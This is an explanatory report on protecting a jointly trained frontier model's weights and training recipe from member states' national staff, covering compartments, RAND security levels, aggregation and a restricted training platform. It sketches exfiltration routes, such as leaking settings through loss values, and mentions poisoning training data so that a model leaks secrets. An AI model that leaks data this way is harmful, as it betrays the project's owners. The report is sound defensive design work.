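# Training AI models in a joint international project without giving national staff the full recipe or the weights

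## What has to be hidden, from whom, and what staff still need to do

In a joint international AI project, several states pay for one AI model, build it on shared computers and divide its use. Each member sends researchers and engineers, called the national staff, to work on the model. Any member may later leave and recall its staff, who take home whatever they have copied or learned. Each member wants its own staff to do real work on the model, but would prefer that other members' staff could not leave with the whole model or with enough knowledge to build the next one. Since every member wants this of the others, the same limits have to apply to all of them.

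### How training works

A large language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle a great many times. The software feeds in a batch of text. The model turns the text, layer by layer, into long lists of intermediate numbers, the activations, and finally into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A loss function scores the prediction: for a single word, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. Working backwards through the layers, the software then computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list, one number per weight,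 is the gradient. In its simplest form the update is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Most large runs use a more elaborate rule, called an optimizer, which smooths the updates with running averages of past gradients. The common Adam optimizer keeps two of these averages for every weight, which together are called the optimizer state. Someone who has an old copy of the weights and receives every later gradient, along with the optimizer's state and settings, can compute the current weights without opening the current file. Gradients therefore need about as much protection as the weights.

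A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the software spreads its weights over a cluster of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network. The chips have to exchange activations and gradients at every step. Because machines fail during runs that last weeks or months, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the optimizer state, from which the run can restart. A long project produces many checkpoints, each of which is a working model.

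Developers train a model in two phases. Pretraining runs the training cycle over an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then adjusts the base model using both examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. The recipe is the know-how for both phases: the architecture, data mixture, settings, training code and order of steps.

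### Proposals and projects

The case for sharing one model rests mostly on cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by the University of Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argued that mid-sized economies can reach the AI frontier only by pooling compute, talent and data. They projected that a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and a leading cluster about $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion, though they warned that the method behind such figures is unreliable. Their partnership would have a few core facilities and pretrain jointly, while companies in the member countries could focus on post-training and applications.

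The memo gives little detail on security and access. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally, release it openly or combine these approaches. They want any agreement to protect members' existing intellectual property and to provide for sharing the secrets that members develop together, and they note that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets far more than on patents. They also advise against renting compute abroad, partly because a provider could exploit its physical access to the machines. They set no rules for which staff may see the weights or what a departing member may keep.

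An earlier proposal paid more attention to security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a US-led project with allies that would concentrate frontier training at facilities with extensive security controls and offer access to advanced chips as the reason to join. Rivals have shared expensive technology before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, the latter nine years behind schedule. They also warn that a partner may gain on the leader through the knowledge and resources it receives for the joint work. They were writing about safety research, and joint training of a frontier model would presumably expose more, so the risk should be greater.

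States have since gained a political motive to build their own models. The US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading American model, and cut off allies as a side effect. Writing after the shutdown, in *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks a state that believed that the frontier matters and that the US is unreliable would conclude that it needs its own model, but he doubts that middle powers are set up to build one.

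Three multinational efforts have begun, but none yet matches the problem exactly. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, according to *Intelligence artificielle* on the news site Libnanews. That would equal about 11,400 processors running continuously, a little under half of the 24,000 in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. The laboratory is not operating yet, but it will recruit its own researchers. Its founders speak of open science but have not settled the licences for models and parameters.

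The other two lean further towards openness. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build a model of more than 400 billion parameters. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the model will be openly available. In Project Tapestry, a consortium of institutions from several countries, the asset that stays at home is data. The organisers' announcement, *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (AI Alliance, 2026), reports two trials that coordinated training across four sites without moving any site's data. A project that publishes its weights has no reason to hide them from its staff, but EFAI could still have something to hide, depending on the licences it picks.

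### An example with eight members

In an invented example, a project has eight member states and one cluster, located in one of them, the host state. The model has one trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte (1 TB), which fits on a memory card. Checkpoints saved during training are larger because they hold more than the weights. A common arrangement stores a four-byte copy of each weight and, for the Adam optimizer, two four-byte averages for each weight, so a full checkpoint is 12 TB.

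One of the seven other members sends a team of 40 to improve post-training. The team is not allowed to see the base weights or the pretraining recipe. The ban also has to cover the weights of the team's own improved model, because post-training usually changes the base weights only a little, and a copy would give away most of the base model. Some methods avoid this problem by keeping the base weights fixed and training a small add-on, which does little without the base model.

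### Four parties to keep out

The project has to think about four parties, who differ in what they can reach and in what would stop them.

A single staff member may be curious, ambitious, or paid by an outside company or intelligence service. They have a valid account and know where things are, but can take only what the account gives them access to and what they hear from colleagues. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report from the American research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how know-how escapes from AI developers. The experts rated recruitment and other human-intelligence methods, along with exploiting weaknesses in a developer's own personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability. These ratings are judgements about companies, not counts of incidents, but nothing about a joint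 project suggests that it would fare better.

A member state that directs its 40 staff is harder to deal with than staff who leak on their own. Each person can bring home a fragment that looks harmless, and an office in the capital can put the fragments together. A company can dismiss or sue an employee who talks, but the joint project would have to ask the employee's own government to punish him for obeying it. The state may also feel entitled to the knowledge because it paid for an eighth of it.

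The host state can get at the hardware without an account on the system, because it controls the ground, the electricity and the police. It can enter the building, remove a machine or attach instruments to one, and vetting staff does nothing to prevent this. Abecassis and colleagues raise a concern about foreign compute providers that applies here by inference, because seven members would be training their model on hardware within another government's reach.

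The cluster's administrators maintain its operating systems, storage and network. On an ordinary cluster they can read almost any file, since they set the permissions that restrict everyone else. The host state may be able to compel even those with no interest in the model, if they are its citizens or work for a company there. A defence that relies on their honesty then fails against both the administrators and the host.

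### Why the weights and the recipe need different protection

Weights are files, so an organisation can keep them on a limited set of servers, count the copies, encrypt them and limit how quickly data can leave the building so that a theft takes a long time. It also helps a little that the files are large and that nobody can memorise a trillion numbers.

The recipe has no such boundary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write of "algorithmic insights", a slightly wider term that also covers know-how for running finished models. These insights sit in source code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, often in several of these at once, so a thief can copy the code, steal a document or get a developer talking. The most valuable ideas can also be short. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models,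 could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A page of notes takes up roughly three kilobytes, about one three-hundred-millionth of the size of the example model, which is too small for any limit on outgoing data to catch.

A thief with enough chips can use stolen weights at once, but a stolen recipe is of no use until the thief also has a cluster, data and capable engineers. After that, the recipe can improve every model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that made chatbots usable. An adversary who had obtained the method before publication could have made each of its own models much better, though it would not have gained a model directly. In the example, a departing member without a large cluster would probably prefer the weights, while one that was building a cluster might prefer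 the recipe.

Recipes also become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a two-year-old recipe would need eight times the compute of a current one. What a member learned in the project's first year therefore matters less by the fourth, provided that the project has kept its later work from that member.

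The two kinds of protection still depend on each other. Weights reveal part of the recipe, since the file shows at least the number and shape of the layers. RAND therefore treats each level of security for know-how as an addition to the matching level for weights. Encryption cannot take back what a person has already understood, so the main defence for the recipe is need-to-know, the rule that people get only the information their task requires.

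No rule can keep the whole recipe from the 40, who will know the post-training methods they work on because they invent some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such methods are cheap enough for a small team to apply to public base models. A recalled team could apply them to an openly available model such as the one EUROPA plans, and the other members have to accept this risk when they let the team in.

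### What the team does all day

The rules have to leave room for the following work.

| Task | What the staff member sees or changes | What may come out with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and selecting training examples | Prompts and the model's answers | Answers in bulk, which can train an imitation of the model |
| Writing graders for reinforcement learning | Scoring code, scores, sample answers | Mainly the team's own methods |
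| Starting runs | Learning rate, batch size, choice of starting checkpoint | Hints about how pretraining ended |
| Watching runs | Curves for loss, reward, speed and memory use | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| Testing and comparing versions | Test scores and the answers behind them | Strengths and gaps in the pretraining data |
| Finding out why a run crashed | Error messages, logs, sometimes the contents of memory | Fragments of code or of the weights |
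| Reading and changing code | Training libraries, often shared with the pretraining team | The pretraining recipe itself |
| Looking inside the model | Activations for chosen inputs | With enough inputs and outputs, the weights of a layer |
| Asking colleagues about odd behaviour | Conversation | Anything the colleague knows |

Hardly any of this requires a person to read the weights. The job on the cluster has to load them, but the person who submitted it only wants a curve, a score or a batch of answers. Staff do sometimes need to know parts of the recipe, however. Suppose the model keeps failing at Polish legal questions after a week of new training examples. The team needs to know whether the base model was trained on much Polish law. If it was, more examples may help, but if not, the fault probably lies in pretraining. The quickest way to find out is to ask someone who knows the data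 mixture, which is part of what the team isn't allowed to see.

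## Dividing the project's knowledge into compartments

The team with the Polish-law problem needs only one fact about the data mixture. In cases like this, the project can share part of the recipe rather than all or none of it. It can split its knowledge into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people and its own technical barriers, and decide how much of each compartment a particular job requires.

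### Who gets what

The project first needs an inventory of its knowledge. The inventory has to list the data mixture, the pretraining code and the settings separately rather than as one entry called "the recipe", because hardly anyone could work without some part of the recipe. It also has to record every place each item is stored, since restricting access to the code achieves little if the design notes stay on a shared wiki. AI coding assistants belong in the inventory too, because an assistant that can search all the code may reproduce parts that its user is not allowed to read.

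Managers then work out the least access each role needs. Besides no access, four grades cover most cases. "Use" means that a person's programs on the cluster can load an item that the person cannot read. "Summary" means that the person gets a written answer from someone who can read the original. "Read" lets the person read the item itself, and "change" lets them read and edit it.

Suppose 15 of the 40 write training examples, 12 write graders and run the training, 8 test the results, and 5 investigate crashes and odd behaviour. The last column of the table shows what their government would have if all 40 told it everything they could.

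| Asset | 15 example writers | 12 training engineers | 8 testers | 5 investigators | All 40 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights and checkpoints | Use | Use | Use | Use | Use |
| The team's improved weights | Use | Use | Use | Use | Use |
| Pretraining code | None | Use | None | Summary | Use, summary |
| Pretraining data mixture | Summary | None | None | Summary | Summary |
| Architecture and pretraining settings | None | Summary | None | Summary | Summary |
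| The team's training examples | Change | Read | Summary | Read | Change |
| The team's graders and training code | Summary | Change | None | Read | Change |
| Final test questions | None | None | Change | Summary | Change |
| Activations | None | None | None | Read | Read |
| Other members' post-training methods | None | Summary | None | None | Summary |

The writers and engineers cannot see the final test questions, mainly because they might train the model on the answers. This rule would make sense even if all the members trusted one another. The team leader counts as an engineer, because leading a team does not justify reading everything in it. The entries for the five investigators are the least certain, because investigating a crash may require the code itself rather than a summary.

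Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible boundaries between compartments, without recommending any of them for everyone. One separates new architectures from the processing of training data, and another separates existing capabilities from future research. They also advise tighter boundaries around techniques that would work on many models or stay useful for a long time. A joint project has a particular reason to separate current from future work, because a recalled team's knowledge goes out of date sooner if the team never saw the plans for the next model.

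### RAND's five levels

An access table protects knowledge only as well as it is enforced. The most detailed enforcement scheme comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who published it in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten took part remotely. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different strength and how well the defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

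The resulting catalogue has 44 methods of attack. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND study of weights. Five of the six new ones concern what people know, say or show on a screen, such as drawing secrets out of someone in conversation or reading over a shoulder. The sixth is poisoning training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Four of the panel's participants had expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research. The panel's judgements about how secrets escape therefore deserve more weight than anything it implies about how the defences would affect research.

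Each level is meant to stop a certain strength of attacker:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the backing of a state |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and the backing of a leading state |

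The numbering comes from RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which applied it only to the weight files. At level 2, weights stay on servers and never reach a laptop. Level 3 gives fewer people access, and only through a software interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Level 4 isolates the storage, uses hardware to limit the rate of output, and adds confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the machine's operator while working on it. The levels for know-how add to these protections, but an organisation can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how.

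A joint project would need at least level 3 for both, because RAND left insiders out of the threats that level 2 covers, and the national staff are all insiders. A member state that directs its 40 staff is more like the attackers in levels 4 and 5, with the added advantage of already having people inside. The host state is even harder to defend against. RAND mostly assumed a foreign government working in secret, and warned that protection would be much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

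### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through all the levels to show what each adds. The training team at a fictional company has found a recipe that reaches a given capability with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on another team, which decides what data to collect next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data's composition, but she does not need the recipe itself.

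With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen saves it on her laptop. At level 1, the company logs messages and has secured its accounts, but any employee can still open the training team's files.

Level 2 adds an informal need-to-know rule. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder who takes over her account now gets only the summary and her own team's files. The rule depends entirely on managers being disciplined enough to refuse requests.

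At level 3 the company makes the compartments formal. It gives them code names that don't reveal their contents: ALPINE for the training team's and SUMMIT for Dr. Chen's. Each compartment has named members, who sign a confidentiality agreement specific to it, and the login system blocks everyone else. Someone inside ALPINE writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Labels on files control where people can save them, and the system can assemble the sensitive parts of a recipe only while a job is running.

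Level 4 mainly adds a separate set of encryption keys for each compartment. Neither SUMMIT's administrators nor someone with full control of every SUMMIT server can read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE have to approve the summary, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies it as hers. If she uses the summary in a document of her own, the operating system applies the same export restrictions to that document.

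By level 5, the teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not handle technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on removable media to a handover point. A researcher who wants to change compartments needs a formal review and may have to wait through a cooling-off period.

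From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen receives much the same summary, but the higher levels make her wait longer and make it harder for a thief to get anything beyond that summary. The scenario covers only one question, and research answers usually raise others. If she learns that efficiency falls when the data contain less program code, she will probably want to know whether the same is true of mathematics. At level 5, that question has to go through the whole process again. The scenario is an illustration, and nobody has timed it with real researchers.

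In a joint project, the person who writes the summary has mixed motives. Dr. Chen and her counterpart in ALPINE work for the same company, which loses money if the answer is useless. The Polish-law team, by contrast, would get its answer from a researcher whose government may want the team to learn as little as possible, and who can always cite security to justify a vague answer. The team would need someone to appeal to, preferably a reviewer employed by the project who can read both the original and the summary.

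### When harmless pieces add up

Even if each summary is honest and permitted, someone who combines several can learn restricted information. Security officials call this aggregation.

Suppose the members' budget report states that pretraining took 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All the staff know that the model has one trillion weights. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their weights on every word fragment, is:

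operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments

Dividing 1.2 × 10²⁶ by 6 × 10¹² gives 20 trillion word fragments of training text. The team also has a summary saying that 1.5 per cent of the text is Polish, which makes 300 billion fragments. Then someone who helped collect the Polish text mentions over lunch that there were only about 100 billion, so the model must have been trained on the Polish text about three times. The team has now worked out a pretraining setting, how often to repeat scarce data, without anyone handing over a forbidden document.

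Patient questioning can achieve the same thing. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possibilities, so ten answers are enough to narrow a share between 0 and 10 per cent to within about 0.01 of a percentage point. A reviewer can resist this by answering in broad bands ("under 1 per cent") and by recording what each national team has already learned, though broad bands are less useful to honest staff. The reviewer also has to know the full recipe to recognise parts of it, and so becomes an obvious target for recruitment.

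Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss aggregation only briefly. At level 3, their monitoring raises an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place. That would catch a careless thief on the cluster, but software there cannot observe 40 people reporting what they remember to an office in a member's capital. Restricting each person to one compartment is also not enough, because a member with one employee in every compartment has access to all of them.

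The project could therefore limit the number of compartments that each member's staff may enter between them. With *m* compartments and a limit of *k* per member, at least *m*/*k* members, rounded up, have to pool their knowledge to cover everything. If all *n* members use their full allowance, the average compartment has staff from *n* × *k*/*m* countries. For eight members and six compartments:

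| Limit per member | Members who must pool their knowledge | Average number of countries per compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 compartments | 2 | 4 |
| 2 compartments | 3 | 2.7 |
| 1 compartment | 6 | 1.3 |

The strictest limit, one compartment per member, would leave at least four of the six compartments with staff from only one country each. If one of those countries left, the project would lose everyone who understood that part of the model. Those compartments would also have nobody from another country to notice if the staff did something wrong. A limit of two or three seems a better compromise, although two members could still defeat a limit of three by planning their choices together.

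Somebody also has to fit the parts together, so the project would need a small group who can see everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that keeping each person in one compartment is especially hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The group's membership will probably be one of the harder points to negotiate, since any country left out will suspect those that are included.

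### A clearance that eight states could share

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit the most sensitive know-how to people cleared under a single national system, such as cleared US persons, and rule out routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust a person with its secrets. An eight-nation team cannot meet this condition as written. They allow an equivalent form of verification in place of a clearance, but do not describe one for a project with owners from different countries.

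The simplest replacement would be mutual recognition of clearances. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes a rule that restricts sensitive data by clearance level, and eight states could apply it jointly if they agreed which of their levels correspond. Each state would then vet its own citizens to a common standard. This should help against outside recruiters, because vetting can reveal debts, blackmail risks and undisclosed contacts. It would not help against a member state that instructs its own staff to pass on secrets. A clearance from that state shows that its government trusts the employee, and an employee willing to follow its instructions might pass most easily.

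A vetting office run by the project would be more independent, but it would rely on the same governments for the files, and a government that meant to use its staff as collectors would be unlikely to record that in them. The project could instead give each of the most sensitive compartments to one country. Each compartment would then meet the single-clearance condition on its own, but the project would depend on one member for it, as it would under the strictest limit.

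No background check can settle whom an employee will obey, so the replacement has to come mostly from the way people work. Level 4 already requires two people for access to the most sensitive material, and the project could insist that they come from different member states. Neither could then copy a file without the other noticing, though both could remember what they had read. Combined with mutual vetting and a limit on compartments per member, this is probably as close as a joint project can come to level 5. It would still be weaker against a determined member state than the single-nation version is against a foreign state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that the full level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

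Some of the measures at level 4 would also cause trouble between members. They include monitoring staff for unusual patterns in their movements, meetings and messages, requiring them to report relationships that could create a conflict of interest, and approving their foreign travel in advance. A company can make these measures a condition of employment. In a joint project, however, the security office could end up reading a researcher's messages to her own ministry, and it could not realistically forbid her to travel home. The members would have to settle in the founding agreement who does the monitoring, because if the host state did it, it would learn which of the other seven members' staff were easiest to recruit as spies.

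### The price in research time

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden, level 3 to bring noticeable constraints like those defence contractors already work under, and levels 4 and 5 to completely change how an organisation works. Their experts disagreed sharply about measures that slow research down. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its burden generally agreed that the threat was real and the burden heavy, but they differed over whether a particular organisation's secrets were worth it. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the need for shielded buildings and soundproofing, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential for protection against states.

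More research might narrow this disagreement, since nobody in it had measurements of lost productivity. A rough calculation can at least show where the team of 40 would lose time. If each person sends one question a week to another compartment, and each answer takes two researchers an hour each and a reviewer half an hour, the 40 answers take 100 hours, or the work of two and a half full-time people. If one question in five also holds up the sender's main task, and an answer takes three working days, eight people lose three days each. That is 24 of the team's 200 working days that week, or 12 per cent. If the answers came in one day, the loss would fall to 4 per cent.

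On these invented figures, waiting costs about twice as much as writing the answers, so the project would benefit from employing more people to answer questions than the workload requires. Faster answers would also make staff much less tempted to ask a friend in the canteen instead.

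## A training platform that runs jobs without showing the recipe

The access table lets the team's 12 training engineers "use" the base weights and the pretraining code without reading them. An ordinary cluster doesn't offer this kind of access. A job there usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so that person can open any file the job can. A training platform runs the job under a separate identity instead. The engineer submits a description of the job and gets results back without logging in to the machines.

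### One job from request to result

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether 20,000 new examples improve the model's answers on Polish law. The job she submits has open fields, where she can enter anything she is entitled to use, bounded fields, which accept a limited range of values, and hidden fields, which the platform fills in itself.

| Field | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | base-K7 | Open |
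| Training examples | polish-law-12 | Open |
| Loss function | Standard | Open |
| Tests | Polish law, general knowledge | Open |
| Learning rate | 0.5 × default | Bounded: 0.1 to 3 × default |
| Passes through the examples | 1 | Bounded: 1 to 4 |
| Computing time | 300 chip-hours | Bounded: up to 1,000 chip-hours |
| Default learning rate | Platform's value | Hidden |
| Older text mixed in | Platform's value | Hidden |
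| Optimizer settings | Platform's value | Hidden |
| Division of the model among chips | Platform's value | Hidden |

Her learning rate is a multiple of a default she does not know. If the form gave the permitted range in absolute numbers, she could probably guess the default from it. Her copy of the form also leaves out the hidden rows, because a field's name alone can give away part of the recipe. For example, a model trained only on new examples tends to lose some of its older skills, and a field called "older text mixed in" would reveal how the project prevents this.

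When she submits the job, the platform checks who she is, whether she may use the checkpoint and the examples, and whether the bounded entries are within their limits. The name base-K7 is only a reference and should be arbitrary, since a name that included the number of training steps would reveal a pretraining setting.

The platform then adds the sealed components, which the job can use but the engineer cannot read. In this job they are the base weights, the training code, the older text and the hidden settings. The job runs under a temporary identity that can open these components and expires when the job ends. The engineer cannot log in with that identity or attach a debugger to the running program.

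The job writes the new checkpoint to storage that only the platform can read, and the platform registers it as law-M2. The checkpoint inherits the restrictions on everything that went into it, including any examples borrowed from another member's team. After an output check, the engineer receives a loss curve, the test scores and the reference law-M2, which she can enter in her next job to test the model or train it further.

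The platform has permissions that she lacks, so she may try to get it to use them on her behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. If the "tests" field accepted any file path, she could enter the path of the pretraining settings. The platform would open the file, reject it as an invalid test, and perhaps quote its first lines in the error message. It therefore has to check every reference against her permissions, even when its own would be enough to open the file.

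### Assembling the recipe only while a job runs

The sealed components can be stored separately and assembled into a recipe only while a job is running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this level 3 measure just-in-time coalescing. After the job, the system removes the assembled recipe or restricts access to it. This leaves fewer lasting copies of the whole recipe and gives a thief less time to find one.

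In the example, the settings, the training code and the older text could each stay in their own compartment's storage until a job needs them. Someone who broke into one store would get only that part. The combined version would exist only while the engineer's job runs, which is about a quarter of an hour.

Pretraining benefits much less, because a three-month run keeps its recipe assembled on many machines the whole time. The service that assembles the recipe also becomes a valuable target, because it can reach every store. Attestation, in which the hardware must report what software it has loaded before it receives any keys, can limit what the service's administrators can do with that access.

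Parts of the recipe may also accidentally remain on the machine after the job ends. When memory runs short, the operating system moves some of what it holds to disk, and when the machine hibernates, it saves everything in memory there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend disabling hibernation, encrypting the disk space used for overflow, and clearing sensitive data from memory after use where feasible.

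### Existing services and facilities

No public account describes a platform that does all of this for several governments, but companies and health researchers have built most of the pieces. These differ in how much freedom they give the user.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, comes close to withholding the weights when it lets customers fine-tune Amazon's Nova models. In the procedure described in AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, the customer prepares data, picks a ready-made training configuration, edits its parameters and submits the job. The trained checkpoint goes to storage that AWS manages. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the customer can't use its own encryption keys for that storage, but can use the checkpoint's location to test the model or deploy it on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

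Customers therefore control their data and the permitted parameters, and can use the model, but AWS keeps the model file. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* notes that security controls also prevent customers from logging in to the main training machine, even to read memory and processor statistics.

AWS requires Nova training on HyperPod, its service for longer-lived clusters, to run in an isolated group of machines. In March 2026 it gave users of these groups a dashboard that shows chip use, network traffic, step-by-step training logs and error reports from failed Python programs (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups*, 2026). AWS said the dashboard was meant to help users diagnose failed runs faster, so customers evidently needed more than a final checkpoint. A joint project should expect its own engineers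 to need more too.

Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gives users far more control over training, though it does not try to keep the weights from them. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that users write the training program themselves and run it on their own computers. The program uses the company's chips through four functions, which generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the training state. By October 2026 the service offered models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Customers could also divide their organisation into projects whose data and training only project members could access.

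Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* says that users can download the weights of the models they have trained. The company loses little by allowing this, since the service fine-tunes models whose weights are already public. The service does hide the details of running a large model on many chips. A joint project could offer the same four functions without letting users download the weights.

Tinker trains a small add-on by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a block of weights *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the service keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin blocks, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *d* columns. The model then uses:

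*W* + *B* × *A*

If *d* is 10,000 and *r* is 32, *W* has 100 million numbers, but *A* and *B* together have 640,000. Although the add-on is of little use by itself, its dimensions match those of the layers it modifies, so the file would reveal much of the architecture. The project should probably keep the add-ons on the cluster as well.

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a system for OpenAI's own researchers, who need more freedom than customers do. Research jobs ran with the least access they needed and could connect only to approved internet addresses. Researchers needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing unreleased weights, and the permission expired after a set period. Because some research required exceptions, OpenAI allowed them, with other safeguards to compensate.

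These controls limit who can access a storage area. Anyone with access can presumably read what is inside. That is acceptable for a company that trusts its approved researchers, but not for a project that wants to keep the weights from every one of a member's 40 staff.

Health research offers a closer parallel on this point. OpenSAFELY, a British platform launched in 2020, lets approved analysts study patient records from English general practices without seeing any of them. Analysts write their code on dummy data structured like the real records. The platform runs the finished code where the records are stored, and trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before releasing them. DataSHIELD, another system for medical data, is stricter because users can call only functions that the data's holders have installed, and these return summaries.

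The practice of sending code to the data would also work well on a training platform. Engineers could test their jobs on a small open model with the same interface, in place of dummy data, and catch most of their mistakes before a job reaches the real model. But the privacy argument for releasing summaries is much weaker here. A health platform can usually release an average over 100,000 patients because it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A joint project's secrets are facts about the whole, such as the share of Polish text in the training data, and a summary may reveal them directly.

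### Fixed jobs or arbitrary code

The main design choice is how tightly to restrict the jobs people can run, and AWS's procedure for Nova is at the restrictive end. If the platform offers only fixed job types, its designers can check each field in advance and know what every job will do. This suits the 15 people who write examples, and much of the engineers' routine work, but nobody can try a method that the designers did not foresee. An engineer who thinks a new loss function would make the model less overconfident has to wait for the platform's staff to build it, even though the idea will probably fail.

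At the other end, the platform could run whatever code she sends, but that code would have access to everything the job can open. A few lines could read the hidden settings and report them as if they were loss values. A run of 10,000 steps that returns a four-byte number at each step could leak 40 kilobytes, or about 13 pages of text. If the platform rounded each number to three digits, the run could still leak about four pages.

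The weights are much safer from this trick, because copying the one-terabyte model at 40 kilobytes a run would take 25 million runs. Arbitrary code therefore mainly threatens the recipe, as long as the platform limits how much each job returns.

Several arrangements fall between the two ends, and a project could use more than one.

**Reviewed code.** A reviewer reads the engineer's program before the platform runs it. If each of the 12 engineers submits five changes a week and each change takes half an hour to read, review takes 30 hours a week, or 60 if two reviewers from different member states read every change. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the reviewers' time, because an engineer who would normally try five versions in an afternoon may manage one a day.

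Review is much better at finding mistakes than at finding deliberate deception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression library whose source code was open to anyone, as an example of a compromised software component. A reviewer in a joint project also sees a team's new method before the team has finished with it, which may suit other members' staff better than it suits the team. OpenAI said in 2024 that it required several people to approve infrastructure code before deployment, and a similar rule seems practical for code that changes slowly and is shared by many jobs.

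**Restricted languages.** The engineer writes her method in a small language that has arithmetic, comparisons and a few training operations, but no way to open a file or a network connection. The platform can check such a program automatically, so she does not have to wait for a reviewer. But someone has to build and maintain the language, and she cannot test ideas that it cannot express. A program can also reveal any value it can refer to, such as the default learning rate, by putting it in its results, so the platform should pass it only values that the engineer is allowed to know.

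**Isolated user functions.** Here the engineer can write ordinary code, but it runs away from the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* describes how Tinker does this for a user's own loss function, which never leaves the user's computer:

1. The user sends training examples to the service.
2. The service runs the model and returns the logarithm of the probability it gave to each target word fragment.
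3. The user's function computes the loss from these numbers, along with how much the loss would change if each of them changed slightly.
4. The user's computer returns those rates of change.
5. The service uses them to compute the gradient for the weights.

The fifth step works because of the chain rule of calculus. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on be the logarithms that the service returned, and let *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on be the rates of change that it received. The service treats the *g*'s as constants and computes the gradient of a simple substitute loss:

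*g*₁ℓ₁ + *g*₂ℓ₂ + …

At the current weights, this has exactly the same gradient as the user's own loss, however complicated that loss is. The user can therefore train the model without giving the service their code or having access to the weights.

Using the engineer's own function requires a second pass through the model. Thinking Machines Lab says a training step then takes 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary one and up to three times as long, so a ten-hour run could take 30 hours. Running the function on the cluster, in a sealed-off environment next to the job, would reduce the delay from sending numbers back and forth, but the project would then depend on that environment having no security holes.

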